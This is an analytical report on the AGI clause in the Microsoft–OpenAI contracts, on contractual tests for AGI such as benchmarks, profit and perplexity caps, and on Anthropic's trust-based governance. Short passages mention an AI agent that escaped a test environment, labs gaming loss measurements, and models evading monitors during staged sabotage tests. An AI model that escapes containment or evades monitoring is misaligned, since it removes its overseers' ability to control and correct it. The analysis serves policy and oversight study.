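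The amount at stake under the October terms may have been larger. Lahiri (2026), in *Microsoft Locks In 20% Of OpenAI's Revenue Until 2032*, cites a report by The Information that the 20 per cent share originally ran to 2030 and that the October agreement extended it to 2032. Ending the payments four years early instead of two would save $40 billion. But OpenAI had announced only that it would pay over a longer period, so the extension may have postponed payments it already owed without increasing the total.

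Even $20 billion is more than the roughly $13 billion that Microsoft had invested. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, so its share of OpenAI's savings, ignoring tax, would have been $5.4 billion. That would still have left Microsoft $14.6 billion worse off.

Microsoft therefore had good reason to doubt any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Even a claim that was likely to fail would have been worth making. With a one in ten chance of convincing the panel, OpenAI would have had an expected gain of $2 billion, as well as a chance of ending Azure's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's API and Microsoft's access to its research.

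OpenAI had as much reason to distrust Microsoft's objections, because Microsoft stood to lose billions if a true declaration of AGI was upheld. To contest it, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to argue that the system was less capable than OpenAI said, when governments most needed a frank account of what it could do. Neither company could have given a credible assessment, which was a good reason to bring in a panel.

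OpenAI had a reason to hesitate before declaring AGI. As it described the terms, the limits on Microsoft's own models applied only until OpenAI *declared* AGI, while the revenue share lasted until the panel *verified* it. Read literally, these terms meant that if the panel rejected a declaration, Microsoft would have been free of the limits and OpenAI would still have owed the revenue share. The full contract may be more precise than the public summary, and either way the risk was small compared with $20 billion.

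### Amazon's investment and the February 2026 statement

On 27 February 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. Amazon competes with Microsoft in cloud computing, and the two companies had to work out how the deal fitted with Microsoft's exclusive rights.

Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement the same day that Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, and that the revenue share, "the contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). The companies added that the revenue share had always included money from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, so OpenAI could not avoid paying Microsoft by selling through Amazon.

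The statement allowed for Amazon's role by distinguishing "stateless" APIs from "stateful" systems. Azure remained the exclusive provider of stateless APIs, which take a request, return an answer and keep no memory of the exchange. Amazon would offer a stateful system, in which AI agents remember earlier work and continue it over time. Any stateless calls that system made to OpenAI's models would still run on Azure. The distinction may matter little to customers, but it determined what Amazon could offer without OpenAI breaching its contract with Microsoft.

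Amazon's investment in OpenAI may also have been tied to AGI. Before the deal was final, The Information reported that Amazon would invest the remaining $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued an IPO. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*.

Amazon's filings with the US securities regulator confirm the part about the IPO. GeekWire found that Amazon may buy the remaining shares at any time, but that an IPO or a "Mandatory Funding Event" can force it to. Amazon has five business days to pay after a Mandatory Funding Event. It blacked out the definition of that event, which could be AGI, a revenue target or something else.

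Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." This rules out deals that AGI would end, as it would have ended parts of Microsoft's, but it doesn't rule out the condition The Information had reported, under which AGI would trigger a payment. GeekWire took his answer as a sign that Amazon's deal had no AGI condition. The public evidence shows at most that two or more people close to the talks described an AGI milestone while terms were still under negotiation. Nobody outside the companies knows whether it stayed in the deal.

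If the hidden event is AGI, OpenAI would have a stronger reason to declare it early than it had under Microsoft's contract, because it would receive up to $35 billion within days. But Amazon would get shares for that money, so it would lose much less from a false declaration than Microsoft would have lost in revenue. The hidden condition may also never matter, because Amazon's commitment expires at the end of 2028 and an IPO before then would oblige Amazon to invest anyway.

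### The April 2026 agreement

On 27 April, two months after saying that nothing had changed, OpenAI and Microsoft published the same text announcing an amended agreement (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, though they will normally appear first on Azure.

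The companies used to pay each other a share of revenue. Microsoft has now stopped paying OpenAI, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a limit on the total that neither company has published. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) gives the percentage as 20.

The table below shows what AGI would have changed under each set of terms.

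| Terms | Who decided that AGI had arrived | Microsoft's licence after AGI | OpenAI's payments after AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, as OpenAI later described them | OpenAI's board | Earlier technology only | Unclear, but AGI was outside the "commercial terms" |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, subject to a test of about $100 billion in profits | Earlier technology only, or everything developed by 2030, depending on the source | Unclear |
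| October 2025 | OpenAI, with verification by a panel | Models and products through 2032, no longer exclusive; research IP ends | End |
| February 2026 | Same as October 2025 | Same as October 2025 | Same as October 2025 |
| April 2026 | Not stated | Models and products through 2032, already non-exclusive; research IP not stated | Continue through 2030, up to the limit |

The limit on total payments can still end them before 2030, but the companies can measure how much has been paid. In the earlier example, OpenAI would owe $40 billion for the four years from 2027 to 2030. If only $30 billion remained under the limit, payments would stop after 2029. Accountants could settle a disagreement about that date, whereas the companies might have argued for years about whether a system was AGI.

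The AGI clause no longer affects payments or Microsoft's licence to models and products. In those respects, Willison and other commentators were right to conclude that it was dead. Microsoft has already given up the exclusivity that AGI could have ended, and the October agreement had already extended its licence to post-AGI models.

The rights to research IP are less certain, because the companies did not mention them in April. They called the new deal an amendment, and terms that an amendment does not change normally stay in force. If the October cut-off still applies, Microsoft will lose access to OpenAI's confidential methods at the end of 2030, or earlier if the panel verifies AGI. But the amendment may have fixed the cut-off at 2030, removed it, or ended Microsoft's access to research IP.

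The same uncertainty applies to the limits on Microsoft's own AGI models. These limits could matter more now that Microsoft wants to depend less on OpenAI. The companies have not announced what happens after 2032 either. Microsoft might lose only the right to new OpenAI models, or it might have to stop using all of them, including older ones on which it may by then have built many products.

*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), published on 28 July, is almost certainly a late account of the April amendment. Malik wrote that the companies had "revised their partnership again", but every term in the article matches the April announcement, including the non-exclusive licence through 2032 and the limited payments through 2030. Neither company is known to have announced an amendment in July.

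### Why the clause went

The companies said the April agreement would give them flexibility and certainty. It made commercial sense because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would have struggled to value OpenAI if a panel's unpredictable decision could end its largest partner's exclusive rights or cut its own costs by billions of dollars a year. In the Associated Press's *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share* (2026), the analyst Dan Ives said the deal put OpenAI on a "strong path" towards an IPO by giving it clearer opportunities in cloud computing.

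OpenAI was also already working with Microsoft's competitors. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, writes that OpenAI had made deals with Amazon and Google, and that the April agreement seemed to approve what was already happening. Microsoft had "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but did not sue. A lawsuit would have been awkward because Microsoft owned more than a quarter of OpenAI.

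Microsoft had an even larger interest in OpenAI's income. Early in 2026 it held $625 billion in orders for future cloud services, and 45 per cent of that, about $281 billion, came from OpenAI. OpenAI could pay those bills more easily if it could sell its models everywhere. Wes Miller, an analyst quoted by Foley, thought that ending exclusivity would also distract regulators who worried that Microsoft was locking customers in. Microsoft was also working more closely with Anthropic and had less need for exclusive rights to OpenAI's models.

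None of these reasons concerns safety, and neither company offered one that did, but the April terms have mixed effects on safety. They removed the financial distortion in the earlier example, so OpenAI can now say that it has built AGI, and Microsoft can agree, without OpenAI saving $20 billion at Microsoft's expense. Regulators and the public therefore have somewhat more reason to believe both companies.

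But OpenAI also has less reason to say whether it has reached AGI. Under the October terms, it would have had to declare AGI to regain its exclusive rights and end its payments, and independent experts would have examined the claim. Now it may never need that review, which gave outsiders a prospect, if a distant one, of a formal judgment on whether AGI had arrived.

Exclusivity also mattered for safety, because people who wanted to limit a parent company's control feared that one company would hold AGI alone. A non-exclusive licence makes this less likely, since OpenAI can now license its models to Amazon, Google or anyone else. But it does not make anyone more likely to withhold a dangerous model, and it may make withholding less likely if several large customers are waiting for the model.

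The largest loss for safety came in October 2025, when Microsoft gained rights to post-AGI models. Until then, OpenAI could in theory have built AGI and refused to let Microsoft use it. Afterwards it could refuse only by relying on the unexplained guardrails or keeping the system for its own use once Microsoft's research rights had ended. Two days after the April announcement, Nadella said on an earnings call that Microsoft would "fully exploit" its access to OpenAI's models through 2032, according to eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*.

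This theoretical power was arguably worth very little. If the reported 2023 terms are accurate, OpenAI had already agreed to a profit test that it could not meet soon, and Microsoft would have had access to every model until then. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause to withhold any model from Microsoft. The clause may also have done some harm, because it gave OpenAI a financial reason to reach AGI quickly and be free of Microsoft.

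Still, the clause worried Microsoft, and OpenAI could have tried to exchange it for a different safeguard. It might have asked for a right to withhold any model that its Safety and Security Committee considered dangerous, whether or not the model was AGI. Such a right would not have required a definition of AGI, and it would have worried Microsoft less if it left the revenue share unchanged. The guardrails may contain a similar right. If they do, OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing them.

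## Deciding when AGI has arrived: definitions and tests that a contract can use

OpenAI and Microsoft changed their test for AGI at least twice before they stopped making payments depend on it. Contracts that depend on an uncertain event are common. A catastrophe bond pays out after an earthquake of a stated magnitude, and a drug company pays a treatment's inventor when a regulator approves the treatment. Such terms work because someone with nothing to gain decides, by a known method, whether the event has happened. A contract that depends on AGI likewise needs a measurable condition, a neutral judge, and protection against manipulation by whichever party would profit from the answer.

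Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* when they tried to define which uses of computing count as improving AI. They wanted a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way, and that would still work after companies relabelled their activities to escape it. In doubtful cases, they would rather restrict harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI development. That preference makes sense for a safety rule, but a commercial contract cannot easily copy it because each wrong answer takes money from one of the parties.

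### The Charter's definition

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison objects that an agreement with Microsoft needs a more concrete definition. Lawyers could argue over almost every word of this one. For example, "humans" could mean average workers, trained professionals or the most capable people alive.

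A definition of AGI that requires a system to beat people at "most" work needs a rule for which work to count. Suppose computer work accounts for 45 per cent of an economy's wages, and physical and face-to-face work for the other 55. A system that beat people at every computer task but no other work would fail if the judge counted all wages, and pass easily if only computer work counted.

The total value of the economy's work also shifts as AI improves. If AI makes translation almost free, translation accounts for less of that total, so a system could score lower on this test because it translates well. Statisticians who measure inflation handle a similar problem by pricing a fixed basket of goods. A contract could likewise fix a list of occupations, and a weight for each, on the day the parties sign.

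The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close to measuring what the Charter describes. It gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model scored 41.3 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

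That is a very fast rise, but 41.3 per cent is not "most". The index also covers only work that freelancers deliver online, and it counts a tie as a success, whereas the Charter requires a system to outperform people. Under the Charter's definition, AGI had probably not arrived by December 2026. A score of 55 per cent would make the answer much less clear, because the parties would have to argue about whether freelance projects represent the rest of the economy.

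### The $100 billion test

The reported 2023 agreement avoided these arguments about human work by requiring only that OpenAI's systems be *able* to generate about $100 billion in profit.

Accountants can check profit that a company has already earned. OpenAI would fail a test based on earned profit, since it projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, according to Axios. Judging a company's ability to generate profit requires a forecast, and its losses are weak evidence that it lacks that ability. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and $12 billion a year to run, and brings in $30 billion a year. It makes a profit of $15 billion in its first year. If its developer also spends $29 billion that year on future models, the company reports a $14 billion loss. Yet the model could make $100 billion in less than seven years if its customers stayed that long.

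It almost certainly would not keep them, because a better model usually arrives within months. A judge would therefore have to make three choices, each of which could change the answer: how many years to count, whether later models belong to the same "systems", and whether to subtract the cost of developing them.

The forecast also depends on competitors. If Google released an equally good model at half the price, OpenAI's system could lose the ability to make $100 billion without changing. A system could also pass the test without being general. Google's advertising software, for example, has earned far more than $100 billion.

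The October 2025 recapitalisation abolished the profit caps from which the reported figure came, but OpenAI and Microsoft stated four months later that their contractual definition of AGI had not changed. They may have written the figure into the contract as a fixed sum, or the profit test may have been only part of the definition.

### Leaving the answer to a board or a panel

A loose definition of AGI can work in a contract if both sides trust whoever applies it. Under the original arrangement between OpenAI and Microsoft, that was OpenAI's board. Its directors could see unreleased models and weigh evidence that nobody foresaw when the parties signed, but they also represented a company that stood to gain from declaring AGI. Courts generally expect a party with discretion under a contract to use it honestly, which would have protected Microsoft against a sham declaration but perhaps not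 against a sincere one based on a generous reading of the definition.

OpenAI's leaders did not seem to think they had reached AGI by mid-2026. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* of a "transition to the post-AGI world" that still lay ahead. They thought AI might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They also set a goal of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", using the term almost as a product name. In a contract dispute, the other side could quote such language against OpenAI.

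The expert panel in the October 2025 agreement would have taken the final decision away from an interested party. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* pointed out that nobody knew who would sit on the panel, who would choose them or how they would decide. If each company had picked one member and those two had picked a third, the third would usually have cast the deciding vote. Suitable candidates would have been scarce, because many people who understand the best models have worked for an AI company, own shares in one or receive grants from one.

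The exact question put to the panel would also have mattered, because it is easier to show that OpenAI's declaration was reasonable than that it was correct.

If OpenAI had owed Microsoft $10 billion a year until the panel verified AGI, each month of deliberation would have cost OpenAI about $830 million, and Microsoft would have gained from every request for more tests. A careful drafter would have set a deadline or made a successful verification take effect from the date of the declaration.

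### Levels of capability

Some researchers prefer a scale to a single threshold. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by the company's co-founder Shane Legg, compares a system with skilled adults. The system is "competent" if it performs at least as well as the median, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The paper separately considers how wide a range of non-physical tasks the system can do at that level.

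The best systems of late 2026 are too uneven to fit this scale neatly. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unresolved since 1859. That is evidence of superhuman ability at one kind of work. But Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index suggests that it is still a little worse than the freelancers it was compared with, since judges should rate an equally good worker's results at least as highly as the freelancers' on about half of the projects or more.

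A contract that used such a scale would have to specify how to combine these results. If the weakest ability determined a system's level, one persistent failure could delay a finding of AGI for years. If the parties used an average, they would have to agree how much weight to give mathematical proofs relative to video editing.

Small details of a test can also decide the result. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar environments where the player must work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in a run that ARC Prize verified, but the test setup was adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models that month.

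If a contract had defined AGI as matching people on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI would have reached it with one setup but not the other. The choice of setup also changes which company's model is ahead. The test looked very demanding in March, but by the end of the year it was nearly useless as a long-term trigger.

It is also hard to tell from a higher score how much progress a model has made. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI works like a thermometer, on which every degree represents the same increase in heat. A contract can still use a score as a threshold. But a model halfway to the threshold may not be halfway to AGI, so it would be a mistake to reduce a partner's rights in proportion to the score.

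### Computing power

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is much easier to measure than general ability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and a 2025 California law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶. The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI also used compute limits to restrict some of Microsoft's own models. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before it starts, so both parties to a contract can plan.

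But developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had disclosed that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A trigger set at 10²⁶ would have missed these models, including some that advanced the state of the art.

A fixed computing threshold becomes less accurate over time. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations at signing would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and the threshold would be nine times too high. Computing power works better as a simple way to choose which models to examine closely than as a definition of AGI.

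### The same systems under each test

| Test | Evidence in late 2026 | Has AGI arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| Charter definition | 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which excludes physical work | Probably not |
| $100 billion in profit earned | OpenAI projected a $14 billion loss for the year | No |
| Ability to generate $100 billion | A forecast of prices, costs and competition | Open to dispute |
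| OpenAI's board | No known declaration | No |
| Expert panel | No known declaration to review | No answer |
| Matching people on ARC-AGI-3 | 100 per cent with an adapted setup, 70.3 and 79 per cent with the standard one | Depends on the setup |
| Scale of levels, by best ability | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Yes, at the highest level |
| Scale of levels, by weakest ability | Freelance work slightly below professional standard | No |
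| More than 10²⁶ operations | Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer | No, for most of them |

If AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, whether it has arrived is a close call. The mathematics results would have persuaded many people a few years ago that it had, but the freelance results suggest that the best systems still often fall short on ordinary paid projects. A reasonable judge could decide either way, so this definition is a poor basis for a contract term that would move billions of dollars from one company to another.

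### Perplexity as a yardstick

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They avoided the question of whether AGI has arrived. The limits could rise over time, but a lab would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They wanted shared rules so that cautious labs would not fall behind. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

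Their suggested measure was perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had put forward eight days earlier. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. To test it, researchers give it text it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each correct token. Over *N* tokens, the loss, or log-perplexity, is

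*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

and the perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its loss is about 1.04 and its perplexity about 2.8. It is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between 2.8 equally likely options. Better models have lower scores.

Pachocki argues that most advances in AI use what a model learns by predicting text, so a measure of how well it predicts text tracks the underlying progress. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of his figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these figures use natural logarithms, a model's typical probability for the correct token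 rose from about 37 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent at 0.76.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by Cotra and Denain (2026) for the AI evaluator METR, found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one, so a committee that set a new limit once a year would be too slow.

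Perplexity would make a bad definition of AGI. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A lab can use the score to tell that a new model is probably stronger than the last one, and then test what the new model can do.

### Kaplan's objections

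On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that a limit based on loss would have serious drawbacks. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), describes these drawbacks in detail.

Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on a combined measure of capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

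In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that, among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best such models overall (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If the leading labs' models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure about, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

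Kaplan also thinks labs could cheat very easily. A limit would forbid losses *below* a certain figure, so a lab would want its model to look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, though it might be extremely capable. A less obvious trick would be to cut the probability of every real token by a tenth and give the difference to a meaningless symbol. That adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then have a measured loss of about 0.81 and satisfy a limit of 0.76. Its developer could delete the symbol afterwards and recover the original model.

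An auditor with access to the code would catch this trick, but might find other changes harder to judge. Labs already divide text into tokens differently, for good technical reasons. If the total loss on a passage is 900, a model that splits it into 1,000 tokens averages a loss of 0.90 per token, while an equally good model that splits it into 1,200 averages 0.75. Scoring by the character would fix this problem. OpenAI also measured its models on its own private code, so other labs cannot simply repeat the test. Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could easily build a shared set of test data.

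Kaplan still worries that a cap on pretraining would push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections are strong against a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan wants labs to track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and his co-authors would support even a simple cap if a reasonable third party judged it. They doubt it would work for long, because further reinforcement learning on existing models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems without breaking the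 cap.

### One decision or many

A judge who applies a one-off trigger decides only once, but the question is very broad and a great deal of money is at stake. The parties could reduce the stakes of each decision by dividing the payment. Suppose a licensee is entitled to 20 per cent of a developer's revenue, and the share falls by five percentage points each time the developer's systems pass one of four levels. With revenue of $50 billion a year, each level would be worth $2.5 billion a year, instead of $10 billion for a single trigger. The developer would have less reason to exaggerate at any one level, though the companies might have four disputes instead of one.

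To enforce a graded safety threshold, a judge often needs proof that a system *cannot* do something, whereas an AGI clause requires proof that it *can*. A good test result is enough to prove an ability, but a bad result may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how proving inability became harder as models mastered the available tests. A perfect score shows that a model has at least a certain ability, but sets no upper limit on it.

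The judge then has to decide whether the safeguards are adequate. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A workable rule might forbid a lab from training a model below a loss of 0.72 until auditors have staged 1,000 attempts at hidden sabotage and the lab's monitors have caught at least 990. Checking that result is far easier than deciding whether a system is AGI. The hard part is making sure that the staged attempts resemble what a more capable model would do.

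This work never ends, so the judge would need permanent staff and access to unreleased models. Pressure on the judge would also grow the longer a limit lasted. Larsen and his co-authors warn that labs would keep discovering better training methods that they were not yet allowed to use, and could advance very quickly once the limit rose or a lab broke it.

Constantin notes that OpenAI has not proposed a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh for an opening proposal, and OpenAI put itself at some disadvantage by publishing loss figures that were useful to competitors. But without an outside body to check, each lab would decide for itself whether it had passed, much as Google DeepMind's own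 councils apply danger levels that Google can rewrite.

An agreement between competing labs, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, would have an advantage over a contract between a parent and its subsidiary, because each lab would have every reason to look for tricks in the other's figures. A parent that wants to release a model can appoint the people at the subsidiary who would have to complain.

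## Trustees who elect directors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders tried to stop investors from choosing most of the company's directors by giving that right to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees who own no shares in Anthropic. The arrangement resembles the outside trust that would have protected the fictional laboratory Lantern from Harbour.

Anthropic depends on other companies for enormous amounts of computing power and money. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at $895.4 billion. Investors who pay for much of that would normally expect seats on the board, and a few of them together might expect to control it. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would not stop them from electing directors who never put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic's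 *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors with the right incentives to balance profit and public benefit when its decisions would "reach far beyond Anthropic".

### Who elects the seven directors

When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round in 2023, it created a special class of shares, Class T, for the trust. The trust gained the right to elect more directors over time, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has been able to elect four of the seven since February 2026. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors, but most of the foundation's own directors also sit on that board, whereas Anthropic's trustees are separate from its directors.

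Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, appeared on 26 October. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November and describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9 per cent of the general vote between them | Yes |
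| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders decide who they are. Before the listing, holders of common shares elected two directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Outside investors with voting preferred shares elected a third, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, as the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) writes in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Razavi was still a director in late October, but under the new charter the founders can replace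 her.

Four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

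### The trustees

The trustees choose their fellow trustees by majority vote. They must tell the board's nominating and governance committee in advance, but Zinner doesn't mention any right for the committee to reject their choice. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely.

The trust had four of its five trustees when Anthropic went public. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July, and Anthropic (2026) stressed in its announcement that trustees hold no equity in the company. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October.

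The fifth place became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes to work for the company has a reason not to annoy its executives, even without owning shares. Anthropic could easily address this by making former trustees wait a year or two before joining.

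According to the filing, the trust is meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current trustees cover the last three reasonably well, but none has made a career in AI safety, where they would most need to judge the founders' claims for themselves. The OpenAI Foundation's board, by contrast, includes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

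### The fourth seat

One of the trust's four seats is for a "designated" director. When the trust elects that director, or removes them without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The rule appears in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

The trust can therefore count on only three seats, the same number as the founders. Suppose the three directors the founders elected want to release a new model, while three of the trust's directors want to wait. The designated director, whom the trust elected a year earlier, sides with the founders. The trust votes to remove him, but the committee objects and the employees vote to keep him. The board then approves the release by four votes to three.

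Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust's choices. Stock exchange rules usually require such committees to be independent of management, but Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls the board. This exemption allows Amodei to serve on the committee.

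There is a decent argument for involving the employees. Nobody outside the trust elects the trustees. If the trustees choose directors by majority vote, then without a role for employees, three people could replace most of the board of a company worth more than $1 trillion. Employees also understand the technology, and many presumably joined because they cared about safety.

The employees who would vote also work for the founders and own shares whose price a delay could hurt. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023, and Anthropic's rule would give a similar group a formal vote. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), an employee who joins a competitor loses the voting shares, so people who leave in protest for another laboratory would have no vote.

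The trust has also been slow to use its power. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. The trust's appointees seem to have held four of the seven seats for only about a month, starting in mid-April, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. After Kreps left, the board had three directors from the trust and three from shareholders. Under the charter in force before the listing, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken any tie. Finding a good director during preparations for a listing takes time, but five months is a long time to go without a majority that the founders had spent years phasing in.

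### Changing the trust without its consent

The charter protects the Class T share well. Before the listing, converting it into an ordinary share required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops concluded that any way to remove the trust against its will had to be in the trust agreement, the separate document that governs the trustees.

When Anthropic introduced the trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained more seats. Anthropic regarded this power as a failsafe for an experimental design. The trust agreement, which Anthropic filed with the S-1, sets the conditions that apply now.

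The new share classes affect who could assemble a supermajority. If votes count as they do at an ordinary shareholders' meeting, the founders start with 50.1 per cent from Class F. They also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together 15 per cent of that class by a rough calculation, which adds about 7 percentage points and brings their total to 57 per cent. To reach an illustrative threshold of 75 per cent, they would need another 18 points from the 43 that other Class A shareholders hold, or roughly two-fifths of those votes.

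Without the founders, the same shareholders could not reach even a simple majority. Amazon and Google could not help either side, because their shares have no vote. A rule that counted each class separately, or left out Class F, would give outside investors more influence. Under ordinary voting, however, outside investors could not end the trust without the founders, who would themselves need substantial support from those investors to end it.

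This protects the trust from an investor revolt but much less from the founders, who already run the company and could tell shareholders that the trustees were limiting profits. Large investment funds might well agree.

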